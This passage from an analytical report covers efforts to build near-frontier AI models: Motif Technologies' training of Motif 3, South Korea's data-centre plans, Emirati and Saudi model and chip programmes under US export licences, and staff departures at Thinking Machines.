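South Korea's plans for data centres are far larger than either programme. In July 2026 the country announced $919 billion of investment to build 8.4 gigawatts of capacity by 2029 and 18.4 gigawatts by 2035, according to Kan and colleagues. SK Group is to build 5 gigawatts of the first phase, GS Group 2.4 and Naver 1. SK is also to build the remaining 10 gigawatts. The investment comes to about $50 billion per gigawatt, compared with $38 billion for the Memphis campus.

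Kan and colleagues have identified three active sites with a combined 4.4 gigawatts planned. They think the schedule is aggressive but achievable because the regulations are favourable and the president has staked his reputation on it. At the usual building time of about two years per gigawatt, Korea would have to start building nearly all of the first phase by about mid-2027.

Ten thousand Vera Rubin chips for the frontier programme would draw some tens of megawatts, well under 1% of the capacity planned for 2029. Kan and colleagues expect the owners to sell much of the rest to Anthropic or OpenAI, as SpaceX has done in Memphis. The buildings would still give Korea room to expand if its own model turned out well.

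Chips may be harder to secure than buildings. Korea's AI chip designers, Rebellions and FuriosaAI, are well behind Nvidia in software and in the number of chips deployed, so the plan depends on Nvidia's deliveries. Korea has more bargaining power than most countries because its memory maker SK Hynix is one of Nvidia's most important suppliers. SK Group has already committed to 2 gigawatts of Rubin chips, and Samsung reportedly plans a cluster of more than 50,000 Nvidia GPUs, at least five times as many as the state intends to buy for its national model.

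## Motif Technologies: a team of under thirty and 768 chips

Motif Technologies, which made Motif 3, the highest-scoring model in South Korea's contest, had raised $17 million and employed fewer than thirty people. Its 768 B200 GPUs draw less than 2 megawatts, as Kan and colleagues note, under a fifth of the power of the cluster Mistral used to train Large 4. 서 (2026) reports in *엔비디아가 선택한 국산 AI 모티프…"내년 1분기부터 수익 창출"* that only 14 of the company's 31 current employees build models, the same number as during the contest.

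Motif had more experience than its age suggests. Moreh, a Korean company that makes software for running large clusters of AI chips, spun it out in February 2025. Two months earlier, Moreh had published a Korean-language model called Llama-3-Motif-102B (Asia Business Daily's *The Day After Tomorrow, Open Source Release of Self-Developed Korean LLM*, whose title translates Moreh's name). The model's name suggests it started from Meta's Llama 3. In June 2025 Motif released a 2.6-billion-parameter model built with Moreh's cluster software. Asia Business Daily's *More Subsidiary Unveils Small Language Model 'Motif 2.6B'* describes the company as a specialist in AMD's chips at the time. In November Motif released a 12.7-billion-parameter model trained from scratch (Asia Business Daily's *Motif Releases New Open-Source LLM*).

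Motif 3 has 314 billion parameters, 25 times as many, but it is a mixture of experts that uses only 13.2 billion of them for each token. The calculation per token therefore barely grew. The chips did have to store and send one another more data, and managing that was Moreh's speciality.

### Splitting the experts across the chips

*Motif 3* (Chung, Lee, Lim and colleagues, 2026), the model's technical report, describes the training system in detail. The model has 53 layers, 51 of which contain 384 experts each. In each of these 51 layers, a token goes to eight of the 384 experts and, as in DeepSeek's V3, to one shared expert. Based on the dimensions in the report, the experts hold about 98% of the parameters.

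At 32-bit precision the parameters take up 1.26 terabytes, six or seven times the memory of a B200. Training needs another 1.26 terabytes for the gradients (the calculated changes to each parameter) and the same again for the running averages of those changes. Motif therefore spreads each copy of the model over 64 chips in eight servers. Each chip permanently stores six experts from every layer. To run a layer, it fetches another 42 from partner chips in the other seven servers.

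The eight chips in a server then hold all 384 experts, and a token can reach any expert over Nvidia's fast links inside the server. Without this arrangement, tokens would cross the slower network between servers in every layer, and the chips would spend much of their time waiting. If Motif used all 768 chips, it had 12 copies of the model working on different text at once.

Memory was still tight. A chip normally keeps the intermediate results of each calculation because it needs them later to compute the gradients. Motif discarded most of them and recalculated them when needed, which took more time but saved memory. It also moved the running averages to the servers' ordinary memory between steps.

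### Eight-bit arithmetic

Like DeepSeek with V3, Motif did the experts' multiplications with 8-bit numbers to save memory and time. It kept a master copy of the parameters at 32 bits, because a single training step changes a parameter so little that 8-bit rounding would erase the change. It also kept the router at 32 bits, because a router makes an all-or-nothing choice between experts and a tiny rounding error can send a token to the wrong one.

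Motif also converted each token's data to 8 bits before sending it to the experts instead of on arrival. This halved the traffic and, because every token goes to eight experts, replaced eight conversions with one. Calculating the gradients requires the experts' parameters in a second 8-bit layout, which each chip built from the copy it already had instead of fetching another. Chung and colleagues found that the extra rounding did no measurable harm.

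### Cutting the traffic between chips

The slowest chip sets the pace of every training step. The standard software Motif used finishes one exchange of gradients before it starts the next, and the calculation stalls in the meantime. Motif changed the software to run several exchanges in the background. Motif also let the copies of the model exchange gradients once per step instead of after every small batch. In 22 of the 51 expert layers, chips kept the experts they had fetched until the end of the step, so they fetched them only once per step.

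Long sequences also made it hard to divide work evenly among chips. Motif used sequences of 256,000 tokens late in pretraining, and when it later trained the model on example tasks of that length, it had to split each sequence across eight chips. The work was uneven because each sequence contained many separate documents and the software skips comparisons between them. In one sequence of 473 documents, the last chip had 3.5 times the average work.

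In three quarters of the layers in Motif's model, a token looks back only 128 tokens, so each chip needs only a small amount of data from its neighbour. Sending only this data cut the traffic in these layers about a thousandfold. In the other layers, where a token can look back over the whole document, Motif split the attention work for the entire sequence equally among the chips. It also estimated the work in each sequence beforehand and assigned the heaviest ones to the chips with the least work.

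### Muon and the shrinking keys

Motif updated most parameters with Muon, which evens out the change to each matrix so that a few strong directions don't dominate. Muon has to process a whole matrix at once, but the matrices are spread over many chips. In an earlier method, every chip rebuilt and processed the same matrices. Motif instead had a single chip process each matrix. The experts' matrices didn't have to be sent between chips because each chip already stored whole experts.

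Muon also tends to inflate attention scores, which measure how much each earlier token matters to the current one. A model computes these scores by comparing a list of numbers for the current token, called a query, with the stored key of each earlier token. If the scores grow too large, training can become unstable. To prevent this, Moonshot shrinks the parameters that produce the queries and keys by the same factor whenever the largest score exceeds a limit.

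In Motif's design five sets of queries share each set of keys. When the team tried the equal division, it shrank the shared keys faster than training could restore them, and they headed towards zero. Motif therefore put less of the burden on the keys:

shrink keys by γ^r and queries by γ^(1−r), where γ = τ/S and r = 1/(1+√5) ≈ 0.31

Motif set the limit at 100 for most of pretraining. If a score reached 200, γ would be 0.5, so the software would multiply the keys by 0.81 and the queries by 0.62, halving the score. The keys fade because Muon is combined with shared keys, so copying Moonshot's recipe would not have been enough without also noticing the fading and working out its cause.

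### Keeping 384 experts working

Mixtures of experts tend to collapse. If the router happens to send more tokens to a few experts early on, those experts get more training, improve and receive still more tokens, while the rest learn almost nothing. Motif added random noise to the router's scores at the start of training so that the router sent tokens to more experts, then gradually removed the noise. It also adjusted the scores to favour underused experts and penalised imbalance, most heavily in the early layers.

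Routing in the early layers still collapsed occasionally. When it did, the engineers replaced the faulty router with a copy of the one from a neighbouring layer, and no collapses occurred after the last replacement. To catch such failures, they monitored the ratio of the least-used expert's token count to a typical expert's. They treated a ratio above 0.7 as healthy and one below 0.3 as a sign of starvation. An expert can receive plenty of tokens and still contribute almost nothing or duplicate another expert, so they also tracked the size and similarity of the experts' outputs.

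Very large values inside the model were another danger. Motif used a DeepSeek design that passes four parallel streams of data between layers and can double a layer's contribution. Over 53 layers, the doubling produced extreme values, so Motif gradually lowered the maximum multiplier from two to one. A penalty on large outputs removed the isolated extremes but not the overall growth, which the team only monitored.

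### Nvidia's data and seven teachers

Motif pretrained the model on about 12.5 trillion tokens. Roughly 70% came from Nemotron, a collection that Nvidia had already published, though Motif filtered parts of it again. The team collected most of the rest itself. It began with 19 datasets, mainly general web text, and ended with 57, raising the share of science, mathematics and code along the way.

Motif also trained its own tokenizer, the software that cuts text into tokens, using a published method that can turn a common phrase such as "of the" into one token. In Motif's tests, it produced 24–37% fewer tokens for Korean text than four other developers' tokenizers. With any of those four, the 12.5 trillion pretraining tokens would have been more than 15 trillion, so the tokenizer saved at least a sixth of the pretraining compute.

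For post-training, Motif first trained a trial version on example conversations and tasks, found where it went wrong, and wrote new examples for those cases. It then discarded the trial version and trained the pretrained model again on the full set. From the resulting model it made seven specialists, which it called teachers, training six of them with reinforcement learning.

| Teacher | Practice tasks | What earned a reward |
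|---|---|---|
| Tool use | Tasks in a computer terminal, up to 100 turns and one hour each | Software confirmed the final result |
| Professional work | Spreadsheets, slides and reports | An AI judge preferred the document to a reference |
| Software engineering | Changes to public code projects | None; it imitated model-written solutions that had passed the tests |
| Long texts and abstention | Hard questions, often over very long inputs | 1 for a correct answer, 0.666 for a partial one, 0.333 for declining, 0 for a wrong one |
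| Mathematics | Competition problems to research-level proofs | Checking software, or an AI judge for proofs |
| Code and science | Programming and scientific computing | Tests run on the code, or an AI judge |
| Chat | Dialogue and safety, largely in Korean | An AI judge found none of eight faults, with a bonus for medium length |

Motif then merged the seven into one model, much as DeepSeek did with V4's specialists. DeepSeek used the specialist's probabilities for every possible next token, whereas Motif used only the probability of the token that the general model had written. Training made that token more likely if the specialist gave it a higher probability than the general model had.

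### Three weeks of pretraining, $15 million in all

Chung and colleagues give no chip count, run time or cost, but their figures are enough for an estimate:

6 × 13.2 billion × 12.5 trillion ≈ 10^24 FLOP

That is about a tenth of the compute DeepSeek used to pretrain V4-Pro, and a five-hundredth of the estimate for Grok 4. At 30% of peak, 768 B200s perform about 5.8 × 10^17 operations a second, so pretraining would have taken 20 days, or nearly 370,000 chip-hours. Those hours would cost $0.6 million to $1.1 million at the rental prices that Denain and Wu assume, and about $2.5 million at the price the Korean ministry pays.

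Kan and colleagues estimate that compute for the whole project, including experiments, cost about $15 million. They don't show their calculation, but the number can be reproduced. 이 (2026), in *모티프, 엔비디아 투자 받는다…글로벌 AI '톱5' 도전*, reports that Motif finished the model in about five months. Running all 768 chips for that long takes 2.8 million chip-hours, which cost $15 million at about $5.40 an hour. DeepSeek's final run for V3 also took 2.8 million chip-hours, though on slower chips. Pretraining would have taken about 13% of Motif's five months, within the range that Denain and Wu found for final runs at OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai.

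Salaries would add little. Fourteen model builders at $200,000 each, the top of DeepSeek's range for junior researchers, would cost $2.8 million a year. Kan and colleagues conclude that every major nation can afford to build a near-leading open model, and they are right about the direct costs.

### What other companies had already paid for

The direct costs exclude a lot of work that Motif got for free. Motif Technologies' *Motif 3 NVFP4*, a page for a compressed version of the model, advertises a "fully in-house, proprietary design". The weights are Motif's own, but the methods are mostly improvements on other companies' published work.

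| Part of the system | Published source | Motif's change |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | DeepSeek's latent attention, the Differential Transformer | Combined them |
| Streams between layers | DeepSeek | Lowered the maximum multiplier |
| Expert balancing | DeepSeek | Stronger penalties in the early layers |
| Expert traffic and 8-bit multiplication | DeepSeek's software | Sent token data in 8 bits |
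| Long sequences | Ring Attention, DeepSpeed Ulysses | Chose between them layer by layer |
| Optimizer | Muon, Moonshot's limit on attention scores | One chip per matrix, uneven shrinking |
| Reinforcement learning | DeepSeek's GRPO, Nvidia's software | Connected them to its own training software |
| Pretraining data | Nvidia's Nemotron | Extra filtering, changing mixture |

Motif's most original contribution is its attention mechanism, which calculates two attention patterns and subtracts part of one from the other to cancel the irrelevant matches that both contain. In tests, models of about 10 billion parameters needed 9.2% fewer tokens to reach a loss of 3.2 with this mechanism than with DeepSeek's latent attention alone. Models probably reach that loss fairly early in training, so the saving over a full run may be smaller.

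Other developers had access to all of this material. Nvidia had the Nemotron data and far more chips, yet Kan and colleagues ranked its best open model, Nemotron 3 Ultra, below Motif 3 in September. LG and SK Telecom could read the same DeepSeek papers and also scored lower. The scarce input was a team that could combine the published material and fix the problems that arose, such as the shrinking keys. Lim Junghwan, Motif's chief executive, told 서 that a former employee who had moved to another AI developer described the GPUs there as idle by comparison. Lim has an obvious interest in repeating this, and Motif has not published the share of peak performance it achieved.

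It is unclear how much of the lead came from infrastructure. Raschka (2026) warns that a gap on the Intelligence Index cannot be traced to a particular design choice, since data, post-training and reasoning settings all affect the score. Motif's seven teachers may have mattered as much as its chip software.

Motif 3 almost certainly learned from text that other models wrote, though nothing in Motif's report suggests collection on the scale that Anthropic alleged against the Chinese labs. Chung and colleagues say that the software-engineering teacher learned from model-written solutions, but they don't name the model that wrote them or the AI judges. The examples for the general model came mainly from Nemotron datasets, at least one of which was made for distillation, according to the title of the paper describing it. The report mentions GPT and Claude Opus only as strong models that often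 fail the questions used to train the long-text teacher.

### Tuned to the test?

Edaily lists six of the nine tests that made up the Intelligence Index around the time of Motif 3's release. They include terminal tasks, professional documents and scientific programming, and Motif had a teacher for each. The scientific-computing practice included subproblems of a main problem, the format the SciCode test uses. Some in the industry suspected tuning in the form of extra work on only a model's weakest items, according to Asia Business Daily's *Motif Scores High on AAII Benchmark but Eliminated in Second Evaluation* (2026).

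The ministry found no systematic memorisation, but a model can be trained on a type of task for months without seeing any test questions. Such training is legitimate, and the leading labs do it too, but it can raise an index score by more than it improves the model for users. The ministry attributed Motif's elimination mainly to a weaker usability score.

The individual results fit a milder version of the suspicion. Motif ran the tests on its own model and took the other developers' scores from public leaderboards.

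| Test | Motif 3 | DeepSeek V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (terminal tasks) | 74.9 | 64.0 |
| τ³-Banking (customer service with tools) | 35.3 | 30.1 |
| SciCode (scientific programming) | 40.6 | 50.0 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 83.4 | 88.8 |
| AA-Omniscience, accuracy (factual recall) | 30.1 | 42.9 |

Motif 3 does best where agents work with tools and worst on knowledge and science, as expected of a smaller model with a lot of practice as an agent. If Motif deliberately tuned the model for SciCode, the tuning failed, since Motif 3 scored below all five rivals on it in the report's comparison. The best check would be the newer index, which has more secret questions, but Artificial Analysis' *Motif 3 (Beta)* shows no version 5 score for the July preview because there is no public service for testing it.

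### How far behind, and why

In July Motif said it was three to five months behind the leading models (서, 2026, *'독파모' 참여 모티프 "글로벌 AI 평가서 오픈소스 3위권 진입"*). Its preview had just scored 44, level with DeepSeek's V4-Pro, which was then three months old and had been two to nine months behind when it was released. That puts the preview roughly five to twelve months behind, so Motif's claim was at or below the low end of the range. In August the final version was still 16 points behind Claude Opus. According to Kan and colleagues, a ten-point gap has almost always marked a step change in ability, such as the one from GPT-4o to o1.

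Lim blames the deadline and the shortage of compute, which he says cut the reinforcement learning short. The arithmetic supports him, since pretraining a model as large as V4-Pro on 768 B200s would take about 200 days at 30% of peak, longer than Motif had for the entire project. Skill can explain why Motif beat Korean companies with equal chips, but even a skilled team could not have trained a model that size on this cluster in five months.

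Motif has since started on Motif 4, which will use more reinforcement learning. It plans to release the model in the first quarter of 2027 and aims to place among the world's top five. Nvidia plans to join the funding round, though neither company has disclosed the amount. Its venture arm made contact in July, before Motif was eliminated from the contest. Motif 3 brings in little money because its licence lets anyone sell access to it. The Korean telecoms company KT sells access through a paid service and owes Motif nothing, so Motif is drafting a stricter licence for the next model.

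## The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia: capital first, researchers and chips from abroad

Motif had a good team but little else, while the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia are closer to the opposite. Their governments have oil wealth to invest, plenty of energy and empty land for data centres. But they need American permission to buy advanced chips, and they recruit many of their researchers from abroad. The UAE's best model is probably about as capable as Motif 3, and Saudi Arabia has turned to Mistral for help building a model.

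### Falcon's early lead

The Technology Innovation Institute, a government research centre in Abu Dhabi, released Falcon 40B in May 2023 and Falcon 180B that September. Both led Hugging Face's ranking of open models for a while. The institute trained Falcon 180B from scratch on 3.5 trillion tokens, which took about 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP. That was roughly a fifth of Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4, the strongest model at the time. The institute rented up to 4,096 Nvidia A100 chips in Amazon's cloud for the run, so it didn't need a large cluster of its own.

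Falcon then fell behind, for reasons that are hard to separate. Some of its main developers left in 2023 to found Adaptive ML, a start-up in Paris. That October the US government began to require licences for advanced chips sold to the Gulf states, under the same rules that banned sales of the H800 to China. The institute's later models have been small; the largest Falcon-H1 model, from 2025, has 34 billion parameters.

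### Which models started from scratch

Two other families of models come from Abu Dhabi. MBZUAI, a state-funded AI university, makes the K2 models, which are unrelated to Moonshot's Kimi K2. It also works on the Arabic-language Jais models with the American chipmaker Cerebras and Inception, a subsidiary of the Abu Dhabi AI company G42. Some of these models were trained from scratch, and others started from another company's weights.

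| Model | Year | Largest version (parameters) | Starting point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon 180B | 2023 | 180 billion | From scratch |
| Jais | 2023 | 30 billion | From scratch |
| Jais-adapted | 2024 | 70 billion | Meta's Llama 2 |
| K2-65B | 2024 | 65 billion | From scratch |
| K2 Think | 2025 | 32 billion | Alibaba's Qwen2.5 |
| K2-V2 | 2025 | 70 billion | From scratch |
| K2 Think V2 | 2026 | 70 billion | K2-V2 |
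| K2 Horizon | 2026 | 375 billion | From scratch |
| Jais 3 | 2026 | 375 billion | K2 Horizon |

Alibaba did the pretraining for K2 Think, the UAE's best-known reasoning model in 2025. MBZUAI ended that dependence with K2-V2, which, according to its developers in *K2-V2* (2025), beat Alibaba's older Qwen2.5-72B and came close to the newer Qwen3-235B. Channel Post MEA's *MBZUAI Launches K2 Think V2* accordingly describes the second K2 Think as fully sovereign.

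The university's Institute of Foundation Models (IFM), founded in May 2025, released K2 Horizon, a set of six models, on September 3, 2026. The smallest is meant for watches and the largest for companies' servers. MBZUAI (2026) describes it as the largest fully open release ever, with the training data and code as well as the weights. The institute has offices in Abu Dhabi, Silicon Valley and Paris, so it can hire researchers where they already live.

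*Jais 3* (2026), the technical report on the Arabic models, gives enough detail about K2 Horizon to estimate its compute. The 375-billion-parameter model has 23.6 billion active parameters, and IFM pretrained it on 15.1 trillion tokens:

6 × 23.6 billion × 15.1 trillion ≈ 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP

The 32-billion-parameter model took twice as much compute, because all its parameters are active and IFM trained it on 21.9 trillion tokens. Its total of about 4.2 × 10^24 FLOP was the largest of the six, but only slightly more than Falcon 180B had used three years earlier. If training compute at the frontier grew fivefold a year, it would have risen 125-fold in that time.

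Pretraining all six models took about 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP, close to what DeepSeek used for V4-Pro. IFM could therefore have trained a single model of V4-Pro's size with nearly as much compute. It chose instead to cover every size class, which makes sense for a research institute that wants others to build on its work, but spreading compute across six models makes it harder to reach the frontier with any of them. IFM trained the weights from scratch, but about 10 trillion of the roughly 22 trillion pretraining tokens were synthetic.

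Jais 3 shows what a local developer can add to a finished model. Its developers continued K2 Horizon's pretraining on a mixture of Arabic and English, then repeated the post-training. Only about 19% of this extra pretraining data was natural Arabic text. The team ran out of good natural text, so another 38% was translated or machine-written Arabic. The team also replayed some of K2 Horizon's training data so that the model would not lose its other skills. In the team's own tests, the average Arabic score rose by 9 to 35 points, depending on the model's size, and the largest version is competitive with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 in Arabic.

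### How good K2 Horizon is

IFM compared its model with other open-weight models in *K2-Horizon-375B-A23B-FP8*, taking the other models' scores from Artificial Analysis where it could. The table also includes Motif's results for Motif 3.

| Test | K2 Horizon 375B | Motif 3 | Z.ai's GLM-5.2 | Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active parameters | 23 billion | 13 billion | 40 billion | 55 billion |
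| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 70.2 | 74.9 | 77.9 | 53.9 |
| τ³-Banking | 34.0 | 35.3 | 34.6 | 14.2 |
| SciCode | 42.7 | 40.6 | 50.5 | 39.9 |
| GPQA Diamond | 87.3 | 83.4 | 89.5 | 86.7 |
| AA-Omniscience, accuracy | 23.0 | 30.1 | 24.0 | 23.0 |

K2 Horizon and Motif 3 score about the same, though IFM used twice as much pretraining compute. In IFM's full list of tests, K2 Horizon trails GLM-5.2 on 14 of the 17 with scores for both. It beats Nemotron 3 Ultra on 16 of 17 and ties on the other.

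Artificial Analysis' *Análisis de inteligencia, rendimiento y precio de K2 Horizon 375B A23B* gives the model 31 points on the Intelligence Index, against a median of 18 for large open-weight models. The page doesn't list the index version, but the one used before October 27 is more likely. On version 5, a score of 31 would put K2 Horizon within about a point of the best open-weight model in late October, which is hard to believe after its results against GLM-5.2. On the older version, it was seven points behind the preview of Mistral Large 4, about 15 behind the best open-weight model and 27 behind Claude Opus 5.5.

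Willison (2026) noted in August that Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 27B had scored 52 on the index, one point behind GLM-5.2. Qwen 3.8 27B is therefore probably stronger than K2 Horizon, though it has only a fourteenth as many parameters.

### Hosting chips and training models

Most of the Gulf's AI money goes into data centres, many of them for other companies' models. The host supplies the building, power and cooling, and sometimes the chips. The tenant brings the software and model weights, and decides what to run. The host earns rent and learns to operate a large cluster, a skill that took Mistral months to acquire. But the tenant's engineers choose the data mixture and deal with the kinds of failures Motif had to fix, so that knowledge stays with the tenant. A tenant may also use the chips only to answer customers' requests, not to train models.

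Stargate UAE is the largest example. In May 2025 the American and Emirati presidents unveiled plans for a 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi, starting with a 1-gigawatt data centre. The US Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) called it the largest such deployment outside the United States. G42 builds the first gigawatt, and OpenAI and Oracle operate it, according to EnterpriseAM. OpenAI emphasised that half the world's population lives within reach of the site. Distance from users affects a chatbot's response time but hardly matters for a training run, so OpenAI probably wants the site mainly for serving customers.

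The UAE's advantage in energy and land has limits. At full size, the campus could use power equal to a quarter of the country's current demand, according to Zanon (2026) in *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*. After Iran named the campus as a military target, the UAE decided to replace the single ten-square-mile site with smaller, hardened sites across the country, according to Stan (2026), citing Reuters, in *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre*.

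G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, has presented AI services as a possible export for the UAE, according to EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* (2026). Abu Dhabi's AI investment fund, MGX, has also bought shares in OpenAI and xAI, so it can profit from frontier models that other companies train.

### The American licences

The US government decides who in the Gulf may have advanced chips, and its terms have loosened in stages since 2025.

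| Date | Decision | Chips | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | US–UAE framework | Reportedly up to 500,000 a year, a fifth of them for G42 | Matching Emirati investment in American data centres |
| October 2025 | First export licences under the framework | None for G42 in the first shipments | Firm plans for that investment |
| November 19, 2025 | Approval for G42 and Saudi Arabia's Humain | Up to 35,000 GB300s or their equivalent for each | Security and reporting requirements |
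| July 10, 2026 | Licence-free access in the UAE for its government, G42 and eight American companies | No limit stated | G42's access lapses on April 6, 2027, unless it becomes a US company |

The framework figures come from Middle East AI News' *US to ease AI chip export rules for UAE*, and the first-licence figures come from EnterpriseAM. Bloomberg Government's *US Approval for Advanced Chips Boosts UAE, Saudi AI Ambitions* (2025) clarifies that the figure of 35,000 chips applied to each company, which the official statement left ambiguous. The UAE has also pledged to invest $1.4 trillion in American energy and AI projects, more than twice its annual GDP (Fortune, 2025).

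Semafor's *UAE wins access to US AI chips and other advanced technology* (2026) reports that Washington relaxed its rules on chip exports to the UAE in July, crediting the country's support in the war against Iran, and that no other state in the Middle East has the same status. Previous administrations had feared that chips in the UAE would leak to China. Saudi Arabia still needs licences.

Covington's *US Department of Commerce Grants the UAE Additional License Exception Eligibility* (2026), a law firm's guide to the July rule, lists the American companies as Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI. Everyone who uses the chips in the UAE has to be on the approved list, and training for Chinese companies can still require a licence. The deadline for G42 and its cloud subsidiary Core42 is odd because G42, a national champion, would have to become American to keep its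 privileges. The Bureau of Industry and Security can extend the approval, so the deadline may turn out to be a bargaining tool.

The list favours hosting and omits both MBZUAI and the Technology Innovation Institute, the two main developers of Emirati models. Morrison Foerster's *U.S.-UAE Cooperation Deepens, as BIS Eases Export Control Restrictions on UAE* notes that the approval for government agencies excludes state-owned corporations and organisations that depend on government grants. On a strict reading, a publicly funded university might need separate permission to train on G42's chips inside the UAE, while OpenAI needs none. Organisations not on the list can apply, and the US government has promised decisions within 30 days.

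### How many chips have arrived

There seems to be no published total of AI chips in either country. Microsoft had more than 21,000 Nvidia GPUs in the UAE by November 2025, under licences from the Biden administration, according to Fortune. It used them to serve models from OpenAI, Anthropic and others. The first shipment under the 2025 framework arrived in May 2026, according to The National's *UAE receives first shipment of Nvidia's advanced AI chips* (2026). The Emirati ambassador to Washington expected more within months.

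Stargate UAE's first 200 megawatts would hold about 100,000 GB300 chips, according to a TrendForce estimate in The Times of Israel's *Stargate UAE AI datacenter to begin operation in 2026*. Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus* reports that builders had finished the first two buildings by early December 2026 and that G42 was only beginning to commission them. The UAE therefore probably had tens of thousands of chips in operation, a small part of one year's reported allowance.

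In Saudi Arabia, AMD chips were serving Humain's customers by the end of August, according to TradeArabia's *AMD, Cisco and HUMAIN expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026). In October, Humain announced up to 84 megawatts of additional Nvidia capacity, which EconoTimes' *HUMAIN Plans Up to 84 Megawatts of AI Capacity With NVIDIA* (2026) puts at about 27,000 GPUs. The first GPUs were due in the last quarter of 2026 and the rest in 2027, so few could have been running by December.

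American companies are due to get most of this capacity. Four-fifths of the UAE's reported allowance is for companies other than G42, and OpenAI and Oracle operate the first gigawatt in Abu Dhabi. Of Humain's 84 megawatts, 50 are for an unnamed American customer, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026). It is less clear what share of the chips already running serves American tenants, but Microsoft's fleet alone is probably a majority in the UAE.

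### Humain

The Public Investment Fund, Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, launched Humain in May 2025 to handle everything from data centres to models. Humain took over ALLaM, a family of Arabic models that the Saudi Data and AI Authority had begun. The authority's researchers built most of the early versions by adding Arabic words to the vocabulary of Meta's Llama 2 and continuing its pretraining, though they trained one 7-billion-parameter version from scratch. Humain put a 34-billion-parameter ALLaM into its own chatbot in August 2025. None of these models seems to have an Intelligence Index score, and 34 billion parameters is small by 2026 standards.

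Data centre projects have progressed faster. The Amsterdam-based cloud company Nebius became the first customer in October of a planned campus at Neom, Saudi Arabia's new city on the Red Sea, according to Arab News' *Nebius becomes Humain's first customer for AI giga campus at Neom* (2026). Humain and xAI had announced plans in November 2025 for a 500-megawatt data centre, six times the size of the October expansion.

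In November 2026 a state infrastructure fund agreed to lend Humain up to $667 million. About $293 million is for GPUs that will use 25 megawatts, and $373 million is for substations and power lines that could supply up to 1 gigawatt. Nexithon Technologies' *Saudi Arabia Finances the Grid Before the GPUs* (2026) interprets this as a bet that power connections will become scarcer than chips. The spending would also suit a company that plans to lease out data center space, since tenants can bring their own chips but need someone else to supply the power.

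Humain is smaller than its announcements suggest. In November, the oil company Aramco completed its $2.6 billion purchase of 49% of Humain, according to Arab News' *Aramco closes $2.6bn deal for 49% stake in Humain* (2026). That price implies that Humain is worth about $5.3 billion, less than a quarter of Mistral's value.

Humain has looked abroad for models. On August 24, 2026, Mistral (2026) announced a collaboration with Humain worth "hundreds of millions of Euros". The two companies plan to develop frontier models that perform strongly in Arabic, and to adapt others for cybersecurity and voice. Mistral has the researchers that Humain lacks, and will explore using the data centres that Humain is building. The sum would pay for many training runs the size of Mistral Large 4's. The announcement does not specify who will own the models, and the collaboration will build Saudi expertise only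 if Saudi engineers do some of the training.

### Chips, researchers or purpose

The chip controls probably did not limit the models that the Gulf states built. A thousand Blackwell chips running at 35% of their peak could pretrain the largest K2 Horizon model in about four weeks, and the 35,000 that the US government approved for G42 could pretrain all six models in the family in a little over three days. G42 could also use chips outside the Gulf. By November 2025 it had computing sites in France and four American states, and its Maximus-01 machine in New York ranked 20th among the world's supercomputers, according to G42 (2025).

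There is still a serious case that limited access to chips held the UAE back. Falcon 180B came out a month before the licence requirement, and no Emirati model since has come nearly as close to the frontier. IFM's experiments probably took several times as much compute as its final runs, and the first chips under the 2025 framework arrived only four months before K2 Horizon's release. IFM pretrained its largest model on fewer tokens than four of its smaller ones, as a team might do when it is running out of compute. Renting chips in America was possible throughout, but a state might hesitate to build a national programme on machines that another government could cut off.

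That argument explains caution better than how the two countries have divided their resources. IFM spent twice as much compute on its 32-billion-parameter model as on its flagship, and Abu Dhabi promised most of its new chips to American companies. A shortage of researchers explains less in the UAE, where IFM built a model that beats Nvidia's best open model within 16 months of its founding. It explains more in Saudi Arabia, since Humain went to Mistral for frontier models although it already had chips running.

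The UAE therefore seems not to have trained a frontier model mainly because it has other aims, and Saudi Arabia because it has other aims and too few researchers. Both countries treat AI mainly as an industry to host and invest in, which is sensible for states with energy and capital to spare, and they fund models at a much smaller scale. Those aims can change quickly, though. If G42 received its reported fifth of the chip allowance, 100,000 chips a year, and used one year's chips for a three-month training run, it would get about 7 × 10^26 FLOP, more than xAI used for Grok 4. To do that after April 2027, it would need to become an American company or get Washington to extend its approval.

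## Thinking Machines and Meta: hiring researchers from the leading labs

Saudi Arabia had chips running before it had people who could train a frontier model on them, whereas two American companies concentrated on hiring such people. Thinking Machines Lab, a San Francisco start-up, had a team of well-known former OpenAI researchers before it had a product. Meta, which already had money, data and one of the world's largest collections of GPUs, hired many researchers from its rivals after its Llama 4 models disappointed in 2025. Both companies now have respectable models, but neither has caught up with the leading labs.

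### Thinking Machines: $2 billion and a year of departures

Mira Murati, OpenAI's chief technology officer until September 2024, founded Thinking Machines in February 2025. That July, investors including Nvidia and AMD invested $2 billion at a valuation of $12 billion, according to SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia makes ‘significant’ investment in Mira Murati’s Thinking Machines* (2026). The company had no product until October, when it released Tinker, which lets developers tune other companies' open-weight models.

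Senior staff soon began to leave. Andrew Tulloch, a co-founder, went to Meta in late 2025. In January 2026 the co-founders Barret Zoph and Luke Metz and an early researcher, Sam Schoenholz, returned to OpenAI in the same week, and at least two more researchers were reportedly leaving. Murati appointed Soumith Chintala, who helped create PyTorch, the software most developers use to build their models, as chief technology officer (Outlook Business' *Mira Murati’s Thinking Machines Lab Takes Talent Hit*). By November a third of the team had left, some of them for Meta, according to Стаценко (2026), in *Стартап бывшего техдиректора OpenAI Миры Мурати готовится привлечь $5 млрд*.

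Kahn and Goldman (2026), in *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati’s $12 billion startup*, cite a former OpenAI researcher in touch with the staff, who said people left mostly for money and that OpenAI was offering "insane packages" to those who came back. The lack of a clear product had also frustrated some staff, though the same person thought this had been resolved. Kahn and Goldman suspect a shortage of chips played a part. A young lab has few customers and can use nearly all its chips for research, but Nvidia gives priority to its biggest buyers.

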